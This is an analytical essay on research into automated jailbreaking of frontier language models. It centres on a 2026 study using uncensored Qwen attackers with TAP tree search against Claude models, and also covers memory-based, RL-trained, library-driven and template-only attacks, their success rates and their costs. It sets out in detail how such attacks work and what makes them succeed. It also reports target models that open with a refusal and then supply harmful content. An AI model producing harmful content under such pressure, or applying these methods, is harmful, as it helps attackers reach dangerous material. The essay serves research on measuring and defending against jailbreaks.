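Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker when it had to run a whole conversation by itself with its safety training in place. In 2026, a much smaller model from the same family, this time with no refusals and a search program around it, broke some of the best-defended models available. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) reports that open-weight attackers of about 30 billion parameters found jailbreaks for 5% to 9% of harmful requests, depending on the target. (The refusals and the program both changed, so the contrast with Qwen3 235B doesn't show which mattered more.)

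AI4I's announcement, *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), dates the first version of the study to 15 June 2026. That version covered two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In a later revision, the researchers added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, and judged the earlier answers again by a stricter rule.

### Two attackers and a small tree

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, fraud and medical advice. Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. Both attackers ran on local hardware and had been altered so that they don't refuse. The paper doesn't report benchmark scores for either attacker, or whether they wrote out their reasoning before each prompt, as Qwen3 models can.

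The tree search was TAP with a depth of 3, a width of 4 and a branching factor of 3. Under the printed algorithm, it could send at most 24 prompts per request (3 + 9 + 12). This is almost the same number as in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, but far below the 340 that TAP's original settings allow. A tree this small may miss jailbreaks that a larger one would find.

Franco compared TAP with three other attacks. PAIR ran eight chains of up to 12 revisions. In PAP, a persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example as a hypothetical or an appeal to authority, and never reads the target's answer. The last, h4rm3l, applies six fixed transformations to the request, such as encoding it or wrapping it in a standard role-play template.

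### Five judges and a stricter rule

During the attack, a model called the scorer rated the target's answers to guide the search. Afterwards, a panel of five models from different companies reviewed every answer the scorer had flagged as a success: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them classified it as harmful.

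The rule is stricter than it sounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four called between 58% and 67% of them harmful, so all four of the others usually had to agree.

The first version used three judges and a simple majority, and TAP's success rate was 11.51% on Opus 4.8 and 6.10% on Fable 5. With the new panel, the rates for the same attacks fell to 8.52% and 5.02%. Franco explains that one of the original judges accepted 99% to 100% of the flagged answers, so an answer needed only one more vote to pass. He doesn't name that judge, but it may well have been Qwen3.7 Max, which was on the panel and had also flagged TAP's answers as the scorer.

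The results depend heavily on how many votes are required. For TAP and persuasion together, the rate on Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one vote is enough and 1.37% if all five judges must agree. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required.

The panel could reject false successes but could not find real ones that the scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher. Nobody has checked a large sample of the answers by hand. Franco read a small random sample from the persuasion attack on Fable 5.1, in which about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened like refusals and then supplied what the request had asked for. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. Counting this as a jailbreak is reasonable if the user wanted the list, though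 the user may not have learned anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

### Success on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The table shows the share of attempts that at least four judges confirmed. For TAP, PAIR and persuasion, an attempt is the whole attack on one request. For the fixed transformations, it is one transformed prompt.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
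| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion, one prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

TAP's rates come from 7,826 requests, so their standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, much smaller than in studies with 50 requests. Fable 5's lower rate is therefore not due to chance, but the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 could be.

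The fixed transformations did badly even after allowing for the different denominator. They produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Because several jailbreaks could be for the same request, the transformations succeeded for at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests, respectively.

PAIR's rates are harder to compare with TAP's. The PAIR runs covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. PAIR also stopped each attempt as soon as the scorer flagged a success. Against Opus 4.8, the scorer flagged about 2,100 of the 4,346 attempts, but the panel confirmed only 15.5% of those successes. A better scorer would have let the other 1,800 or so attempts continue, and some would probably have succeeded.

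Franco concludes that the best frontier models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", but "reliably" is too strong for these rates. A search of this size would have failed more than nine times out of ten to get an answer to one particular request, although the attacker could run it again or use a larger tree. Franco also argues that such a rate means a steady stream of harmful answers when a model has millions of conversations a day. But the rate applies only to harmful requests pursued with an attack program, presumably a tiny share of those conversations.

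TAP's success depended heavily on the category of request. It found 274 more jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, and 229 of these came from three categories: cybersecurity, economic and other crime, and child safety. In cybersecurity, the jailbreak rate was 11.4% on Opus 4.8 and 0.6% on Fable 5. TAP did slightly better against Fable 5 in two other categories, political information and personal decisions such as medical or financial ones. An attacker that is good enough for one kind of request can therefore fail almost entirely on another, even against the same model.

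### Blocked requests and answered requests

Franco also calculates success rates among attempts that received a non-empty response. For TAP, these are 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of the difference between the targets disappears. The differences remain for persuasion, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. He concludes that Fable 5 did better against tree search mostly because it more often declined to engage.

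The paper gives the share of attempts that received a response as 91.0% for Opus 4.8, 56.1% for Fable 5 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Dividing TAP's overall rates by these shares gives 9.4%, 9.0% and 11.5%, slightly less than the published figures. The reason is that the shares combine TAP with persuasion, which received responses more often. TAP's own figures imply that about 84%, 52% and 73% of its searches received one. (The paper doesn't explain what this means for a search that sends many prompts. One non-empty reply may have been enough, or the program may have recorded only the last or best reply.)

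A non-empty response can still be a refusal. The empty responses may come mostly from safety classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a request that Fable 5's classifier blocks returns a record with no content. If that happened here, the calculation leaves out much of the classifiers' contribution to Fable 5's security. That is useful for studying the model by itself, but an attacker gets nothing from a blocked request. Some of the empty responses could also be technical failures, because the attacks went through another company's gateway.

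The adjusted rates also don't compare the targets on the same requests. Anthropic says it designed Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block work on malware, ransomware and exploits. If they did so here, many cybersecurity requests would drop out of Fable 5's total but stay in Opus 4.8's, where they were among the easier ones to get answered. To find out whether the two models are equally easy to break when they do respond, one would have to compare them only on requests to which both responded. (Classifiers for cyber misuse can't explain everything, since ordinary fraud is outside their scope and Fable 5 was also much harder to break there.)

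### Other tests of the same models

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the study publicly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, soon after Fable 5 launched, the company disputed an unrelated claim that somebody had jailbroken the model with a prompt.

Anthropic has also published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Franco's judges decided only whether an answer was harmful, which is a much lower standard, so his counts don't show how many of the jailbreaks would rate as serious on this scale.

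*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's program, which automatically combined known techniques, found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Fable 5 within the scope of the test. The Fable 5 result is compatible with a 5% success rate for TAP, because a tree search writes new prompts for each request and each prompt only has to work for that request. The results also suggest that Anthropic's models are harder to break than some other frontier models, so TAP might well do better against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which Franco tested.

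The jailbreak vendor 0DIN also found Fable 5 more resistant than its predecessor. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 91 of the vendor's known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 worked on Fable 5, though the vendor lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. The vendor's own count deserves little weight, but the 11 successes are a reason not to conclude from six failed transformations that fixed attacks no longer work at all.

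Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, may also be harder to jailbreak than the target in the study, which did not model the extra protections around a finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

### Half of the successes came before any revision

Franco reports that a little over half of TAP's successes came in the first round, 247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. In TAP's standard design, the attacker writes the first prompts before it has seen any answer from the target, so these successes involved no reasoning about a refusal. If tree search depended on such reasoning, most successes should have come after several revisions.

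(The totals don't match the 393 and 685 jailbreaks in the main results. The 477 is the total from the first version, which the revision apparently did not update, so the shares are approximate.)

Prompts in the later rounds also succeeded much less often. On Fable 5, the first round sent up to three prompts per request, and the second and third rounds together could send up to 21 more for each remaining request. If the program discarded none, about 1.1% of the first-round prompts succeeded, compared with only about 0.14% of the later ones. Part of this drop was inevitable, because the easiest requests had already left the search. But the figures don't show that reading a refusal helped the attacker write a better prompt, because some of the later successes may have come from trying again. A control in which the attacker writes 24 prompts per request without seeing any answers would show how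 much the feedback added.

The persuasion attack supports the same conclusion. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive prompt succeeded for 597 requests, compared with 685 for TAP's entire tree search and about 364 for its first round. With suitable instructions, the attacker could match most of the tree search's success in a single attempt. But on Fable 5, TAP's first round found 247 jailbreaks and persuasion only 42, according to the first panel. Neither had any feedback from the target, so this sixfold difference must come from the instructions and the extra tries, not from revision.

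Franco takes the gap between TAP and the fixed transformations as proof that adaptive attacks work far better than static ones, but about half of TAP's successes came from prompts that weren't yet adaptive. In these prompts, as in the persuasion attack, a language model had written a plausible context for each request, which takes some skill but little multi-step reasoning.

A search with only three rounds can't show whether longer reasoning would help in later rounds. The PAIR runs on Opus 4.8 allowed up to 12 revisions, but most of their successes came in the first two, which suggests that longer reasoning wouldn't help this attacker later. However, the scorer mistakenly ended many of those runs early, so fewer had the chance to succeed later. The tree search also failed on more than 90% of the requests. A stronger reasoner might have found jailbreaks for some of these, and the timing of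 the easier successes is not evidence against that.

### Attacker, scorer and target all changed

TAP's success rate rose from 5.02% with Qwen3-32B to 8.75% with Qwen3.8-27B, but the target also changed, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so the increase cannot be used to estimate how much the attacker's capability matters. Franco warns that each rate is specific to one pair of attacker and target. He changed attackers because the first was no longer the strongest available, which suggests that the second was better, but he did not measure by how much.

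He gives three reasons to think that the new attacker doesn't explain the whole difference. One is that a stronger attacker should help all attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than TAP did. But there is no particular reason to expect an equal effect, because a tree search can make up for weak prompts by trying again, and a single persuasive prompt has to be good the first time. He also says the gap for TAP is exactly zero among answered attempts, which contradicts his own figures of 9.7% and 12.1%.

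Another reason is that TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, although a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target safer. This is good evidence that the target's defences changed in that category, but not that the attacker had no effect in the others. Franco also points out that both attackers are Qwen models of similar size, but a newer model with 27 billion parameters can easily be more capable than an older one with 32 billion.

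The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted can be used to estimate roughly how much of the rise in success rates a stronger attacker alone could explain. On their median curve, TAP's rise from 5.02% to 8.75% would require the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly to grow by a factor of about 1.4, for example from a score of 60% to 68%, which is plausible for a newer generation of models. Persuasion's rise from 0.42% to 7.63% would require a factor of about 5.6, for example from 60% to 89%, which is much less plausible. The curve comes from older targets and other attacks, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the target itself became easier to persuade.

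Anthropic's own tests support this. Its system card reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic also adjusted the classifiers to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, which may be why more of the attacks received a response.

The scorer also changed, but only for TAP. Against Fable 5, Qwen3.7 Max scored the answers, and the panel confirmed 59.9% of the reported successes. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored the answers to its own prompts, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the reported successes.

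These percentages imply that Qwen3.7 Max wrongly reported about 263 successes on Fable 5, by the panel's standard. If each of these ended its search, the attacker lost the remaining rounds. If all 263 searches had continued and succeeded, TAP's rate on Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, almost the same as on Fable 5.1. That is very unlikely, but even some of those successes would have narrowed the gap. However, a scorer that reports few false successes may also miss real ones, in which case the rate on Fable 5.1 is too low. The available figures don't show which error was larger.

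During the search against Fable 5.1, a single open-weight model with 27 billion parameters both wrote the prompts and judged which ones had succeeded, with few false alarms. In the main TAP experiments of 2023, GPT-4 did the judging. Franco needed stronger models only after the search, to count the successes.

Isolating the attacker's effect would require running both attackers against Fable 5 with the same scorer. Franco agrees that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he has not done so.

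### No weak attacker to find a lower limit

The study shows that a model of about 30 billion parameters is enough to break these targets for some requests, but not that an attacker needs to be that large. Franco used strong attackers to find as many weaknesses as possible, and he didn't try a smaller one. Both attackers succeeded, so if there is a minimum size, it is below theirs.

The results fit a gradual decline in attack success at least as well as they fit a minimum reasoning ability below which attacks fail. On Panfilov and colleagues' median curve, halving an attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly would lower a success rate of 8.5% to about 2.7%, which is still more than 200 of the 7,826 requests.

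The study also doesn't report how often the targets comply with direct requests, a baseline needed to find the minimum reasoning ability an attacker must have. It matters here because the requests include medical, legal and financial advice, where harmful answers are harder to distinguish from acceptable ones than they are for malware.

With that baseline, this set of requests would be well suited to finding the minimum ability an attacker needs. An attacker with a true success rate of 0.5% would usually fail on all of 50 requests but should succeed on about 39 of 7,826. Running a series of smaller attackers against one fixed target, with the same scorer and panel, could therefore distinguish a very weak attacker from one that adds nothing to a direct request.

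## What can stand in for a capable attacker

A weak attacker might compensate by sending more prompts, keeping notes on its failures or training for the task. A program could also take over some or all of its work. The better these substitutes work, the less reliably an attacker's benchmark score predicts which targets it can break.

### More attempts

Suppose that each prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds is then

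1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a probability p of working, an attacker with p = 0.02 has a 70% chance of succeeding within 60 prompts, and one with p = 0.002 has an 11% chance. The weaker attacker needs about 600 prompts to reach 70%. As long as p is small, an attacker whose prompts are a tenth as likely to work needs about ten times as many.

If p is zero, however, the formula gives zero for every n, so a larger budget doesn't help. An average success rate can hide this, because p may be high for some requests and zero for others. The table shows three invented attackers.

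| Chance of success per prompt | 1 prompt | 60 prompts | 600 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every request | 2% | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 0.002 for every request | 0.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 0.2 for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 2% | 10% | 10% |

After one prompt, the first and third attackers look equally good. After 60, the third has broken every request it ever will.

Real requests probably lie between these extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that average success rises roughly along a power law, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts. If b were 0.3 (an invented value), each tenfold increase in attempts would halve the left-hand side, so a 10% success rate would rise to 32% after one tenfold increase and 56% after two. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that this can happen even though each request follows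 the simple formula, because many requests have a very small p and succeed only after a great many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean. Either way, extra attempts help an attacker less and less once the easy requests have succeeded.

Repeated ideas also break the assumption of independence. If an attacker with p = 0.02 sends 60 prompts that are really six ideas, each repeated ten times with the same result, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. That is about the same as sending 60 independent prompts with p = 0.002. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an extreme case in which all the stored answers in one test were copies of a single attempt. Chao and colleagues saw attackers repeat themselves in long PAIR chains, and TAP's branches help partly because each has its own history.

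Varying an attack doesn't necessarily take much planning. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making repeated attacks differ, using Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker. One used a list of strategies prepared in advance. The other used a single strategy and relied on the randomness in the model's word choices. With up to 15 runs per request, both methods succeeded on about the same number of requests, but the single strategy reached that number sooner.

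In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, trying more candidate prompts helped much less than the formula predicts. The attacker, DeepSeek-R1, draws on a library of strategies from earlier attacks. It jailbroke OpenAI's o4-mini on 21.2% of 400 requests with one candidate per round and on 26.1% with eight. Eight independent attempts, each with a 21.2% chance on every request, would have succeeded on 85%. Searching over combinations of strategies raised the rate to 33.7%, but the algorithm as printed then sends at least 72 prompts per round, so this isn't a comparison at equal numbers of prompts.

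More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, it will report a false success on 45% of requests after 60 failed attempts at each (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tests repetition without an attacker model by sending each request several times unchanged. The success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter judge and 42% according to an informal reading by the researchers. Even the lowest figure means that some targets can be broken by repeating a request, which takes no reasoning ability.

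### Memory of failures

An attacker that has a record of why its prompts failed should waste fewer of them. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-turn attack built around this idea. A judge scores each answer, and if a prompt brings the target no closer to complying, the program removes that exchange from the conversation the target sees. The attacker's side keeps a short note of what it tried and why the attempt failed.

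The attackers were Mistral Small and Mistral Large, both from February 2024, whose exact sizes are not public. Each attacker also ran three other multi-turn methods: Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack. Each run could send up to 20 prompts, and a method counted as succeeding on a request if any of five runs succeeded. The table averages the published success rates over six targets, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. Judging by the percentages, the tests used about 90 requests from HarmBench and only 15 from the second set, Crescendo Tasks.

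| Method | HarmBench, small attacker | HarmBench, large attacker | Crescendo Tasks, small attacker | Crescendo Tasks, large attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 9% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| GOAT | 7% | 10% | 23% | 36% |
| Crescendo | 8% | 4% | 28% | 26% |
| With memory of failures | 25% | 29% | 40% | 58% |

On average, the small attacker with memory did better than the large attacker with any of the other methods. Novikova and colleagues put its advantage at up to 34 percentage points, but that figure comes from a comparison with Crescendo on GPT-4o mini, where Crescendo did worst. Against the best of the three methods on the same target, the advantage is about 25 points.

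When both attackers had memory, the larger model still scored 4 points higher on HarmBench and 18 points higher on Crescendo Tasks. Model size made little difference to the other methods on HarmBench, where switching to the large attacker changed their results by only −4 to +3 points. The experiment therefore shows that a better program can improve results more than switching from Mistral Small to Mistral Large, but not that it can make up for any lack of ability.

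The program's success isn't all due to memory either. In a separate test on two combinations of target and requests, the large attacker averaged 51.1% with the full program and 36.1% without a record of rejected prompts. On the same combinations, it averaged between 10% and 18% with the other three methods, of which GOAT was the best. Memory therefore accounts for less than half of the program's lead over GOAT.

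Novikova and colleagues tested memory only with the large attacker, so their published results can't show whether it replaces ability or simply improves the attack. It would be replacing ability if it helped the small model more, for example by adding 30 points for the small model and 15 for the large one, rather than the same amount for both.

The judge may also supply some of the reasoning. When the attacker received the judge's explanation of each failure instead of the compact notes, it succeeded 48.3% of the time, almost as often as with the full program. Every run used the same 32-billion-parameter judge, so the small attacker didn't have to work out by itself why a prompt had failed. It did have to write its own notes, and these were sometimes misleading. In some failed attacks, it kept changing the subject and recorded the new subject as the promising one.

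### Training for the task

Training can make a model better at writing jailbreaks without making it much better at anything else. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes prompts, a judge scores the results, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. A small model trained this way could be far more dangerous than its exam scores suggest. Panfilov and colleagues allowed for this exception in their capability curve.

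*SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes a multi-turn attacker that learns both to write prompts and to decide when it has succeeded, so it needs no judge during an attack. With one attack per request, it averaged 59.6% on HarmBench against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 13.8 points above the previous best method. That is far higher than the 5% to 9% that Franco measured for TAP against recent Claude models, but the targets, requests and judges all differ. The average could also hide a failure on one target, since three rates of 79% and one of zero would give almost the same result.

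Since training takes many prompts, an attacker would prefer to train against an open-weight model on its own hardware before moving to the real target. *TROJail* (2025) reports that attackers trained against one model can break others, and do so more often if the model they trained against was hard to break. Two attackers trained against easier models reached success rates of only 73% and 56% on unfamiliar ones.

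*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) finds the same pattern, and signs that attackers learn the weaknesses of particular models. An attacker trained on gpt-oss did well against Qwen2.5-7B but less well against Llama-3.1-8B. Training on two model families at once gave 86% on those families and 90% on the Qwen family, which the attacker had not seen. The Qwen models were presumably easier to attack, since training shouldn't help more against models left out of it.

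These results make it plausible that training can replace some general ability, but they don't show how much. Measuring that would require training models of several sizes in the same way and testing each against the same targets before and after. If the trained models had similar success rates, general ability would matter little after training. If the larger ones still did better, training would have helped models of all sizes without removing the advantage of general ability.

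### A library in place of invention

The learning can also happen outside the attacker model. In *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), a program learns which of 164 prepared strategies tend to work on a given target. It fills in a template for the chosen strategy and may reuse wording from earlier successful prompts. An unchanged 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B, helps draft the prompts when the search is going badly.

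On six of seven targets, this system succeeded for 46% (GPT-4o mini) to 98% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of 520 requests, using at most ten prompts per request. TAP succeeded for 4% to 32% on the same six. The comparison favours the new system, because the evaluator that guided its search also scored the final results. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh scored a smaller set of answers with nine judging procedures, no method came first under all of them.

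In tests on 52 of the requests, success on GPT-4o mini fell from 61.5% to 23.1% without the library of earlier successes. On DeepSeek-V3.2, which nearly every strategy seems to have broken, it went from 96.2% to 98.1%, a difference of one request. The library helped most on the model where prompts were least likely to work, which is also where a capable attacker would have been most useful.

The library contains jailbreaks written by people and successful prompts from other attack methods. Discovering an attack can take much more ability than repeating it, so a weak model can reuse prompts that a more capable person or model found, at least until the developer trains the target to refuse that kind of prompt.

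On the seventh target, GPT-OSS-120B, the system failed on all 520 requests, as did TAP and the other three methods. The system sent up to 5,200 prompts without a success, which suggests that p was close to zero for this kind of attack, in which each prompt stands alone. Raising the limit from ten prompts per request to a hundred would probably have helped little.

### No attacker model at all

At the extreme, no model plays the attacker. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Aligned LLMs via Lexical Anchor Tree Search* (Kulshreshtha, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search that runs on fixed message templates. To fill in the next template, the program compares the target's text with the harmful request, using standard measures of word and sentence similarity. The target writes everything else. GPT-4o mini tidies the target's output so that the program can parse it, and three models vote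 on whether an answer is a jailbreak.

The table compares this search with TAP on two sets of requests.

| Target | No attacker model, AdvBench | TAP, AdvBench | No attacker model, HarmBench | TAP, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 79% | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 49% | 69% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 6% | 96% | 9% |
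| Llama-2-7B | 70% | 9% | 87% | 9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% | 74% | 98% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 68% | 97% | 73% |

The search averaged about 6.4 queries on AdvBench, compared with 25 per success for TAP. The paper's summary lists the search's success rate on the latest GPT, Claude and Llama models as 97% to 100%, but the measured rates for Claude Opus 4.5 are far lower. No person checked the answers, so the rates also depend on the three automatic judges.

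If these results hold up, tree search in general doesn't require a minimum level of ability in the attacker model, because a search can succeed without an attacker model. TAP could still require a minimum, since its program can't do anything until a model writes a prompt. The results also suggest that other ordinary-language attacks can work on Llama-2-7B, even though it resisted TAP almost completely.

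The attack still uses a capable writer, because the target itself writes the text and the program only steers it. The capability gap between writer and target is therefore always zero. A more capable target might even write better material for the program to work with, but Claude Opus 4.5 was among the hardest to break, so good safety training can outweigh this.

A fixed program also can't respond to anything its designers didn't foresee. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested a defence that adds an instruction to put safety ahead of the user's request. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 99% to 18% for GPT-5.1 and from 96% to 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 (61% to 50%) and GPT-4o (100% to 95%). An attacker model could read the new refusals and try something else, and this may be the main benefit of reasoning ability once a good program exists. Running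 TAP against the same defence with a weak and a strong attacker would test this.

### One attacker in different programs

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of an attack's success is due to the program. They split five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts and ran every attack with the same attacker model, Qwen-2.5-32B, the same limit of ten exchanges with the target, and the same three judges, whose verdict had to be unanimous. Success rates still ranged from 18% to 67% on GPT-4o and from 8% to 25% on GPT-5. These differences are comparable to those Sabbaghi and colleagues found between Vicuna and Mixtral.

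Some programs depended much more than others on a large budget. When the limit fell from 50 exchanges to 10, with fewer retries and strategies, the success rate of an attack called X-Teaming dropped from 77% to 45% on Llama-3-8B. The rate for Crescendo, which follows a single strategy, dropped only from 61% to 58%. Extra attempts are evidently a better substitute for a capable attacker in programs that restart with a new strategy than in those that keep to one.

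Zhang and colleagues then replaced one part of Crescendo at a time. Its method of generating prompts mattered more than its rules for revising them or deciding when to retry. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful attacks, write each prompt after reading the target's previous answer, while the other three plan their prompts in advance. Combining Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's rules produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets. Its success rate on GPT-5 was 39%, compared with 25% and 33% for the originals. The two exceptions were Claude models, on which plain Crescendo did better.

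Every version used the same attacker model to generate prompts, so the differences between versions come from the model's instructions and from what it could read. The finding therefore doesn't show that the attacker model accounts for most of an attack's success. It does suggest that a more capable model would help most with prompt generation, where the model does most of its work. Because the parts are interchangeable, the same software could run each program with a series of weaker attackers to test which programs keep working.

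## What attacker capability means for the level of threat

If a small model in a good program can find jailbreaks, many people can attempt the attack. How much harm they could do is a separate matter. Suppose N people are willing and able to run the attack, each pursues m harmful requests, a share s of those requests succeeds, and each success adds harm h beyond what the person could have done anyway. The total is then roughly

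N × m × s × h.

The attacker model's ability affects both s and N, the latter because it determines who has a good enough model. It has little effect on h, which depends mostly on the information the target model can provide. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 people each try ten requests at a 5% success rate, they get 5,000 harmful answers. If 100 people with a much better attacker model each try ten requests at a 50% success rate, they get 500. A low success rate can therefore be the bigger problem if far more people can achieve it. The formula is crude, though, because h ranges from an insult to help with a weapon, and one success can do more harm than thousands of others.

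The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a framework that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on the same four components as Anthropic's draft scale. Each component gets a score from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The gain over existing tools and the scope of the jailbreak measure its severity, while ease of use and ease of discovery measure its likelihood.

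Rating a tree search's prompts one by one would understate the threat from the search. A prompt that works for only one request would score 0 for scope, but the program can write a new prompt for the next request.

### A low floor and a high one

If a tree-search jailbreak requires little reasoning ability, the attacker model can run on a single graphics card. At 4 bits per parameter, a common degree of compression, the 27 billion parameters of Franco's newer attacker model take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Running the model on one's own computer also means that no company sees what it writes.

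People without such a card can rent an open-weight model cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of a simulated cyberattack that uses 100 million tokens at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the attacker in a tree search reads and writes 5,000 tokens for each prompt (an invented figure), a full search of 340 prompts would use 1.7 million tokens and cost 78 cents with GLM-5.2 or 2 cents with DeepSeek. The search could cost more per token than the cyberattack, because long cyberattack runs reread much of the same text and providers often charge less for that. Still, the attacker model is a minor expense compared with the target's fees and the risk of losing an account.

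If a tree-search jailbreak takes a lot of reasoning ability, an attacker needs a model near the frontier and usually has to rent it from its developer. The developer can train the model to refuse to write jailbreaks and can close the accounts of people who keep asking. This works only if every frontier developer is careful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. FAR.AI tested for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but a jailbreak that gets a model to help with those would presumably also get it to write jailbreak prompts against a better-defended model.

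If a tree-search jailbreak requires a model with strong reasoning ability, this restricts only who can discover jailbreaks. Once somebody with a frontier model publishes a prompt that works for many requests, anyone can paste it into a chat window until the developer blocks it. The restriction would also be temporary, because open-weight models eventually reach the level of today's frontier.

### How many months open-weight models are behind

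Better open-weight attackers increase the threat to models already in service, such as one released a year ago, because their safety training stays the same unless the developer updates it. But Panfilov and colleagues' curve implies that an unchanged attacker does worse against each more capable generation of targets. The level of threat to the newest models therefore depends on whether open-weight attackers are catching up with the frontier.

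Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It grows to six months if the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher.

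In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months before its release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

Two later estimates use other indices. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

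| Source | Type of test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Cybersecurity | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
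| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

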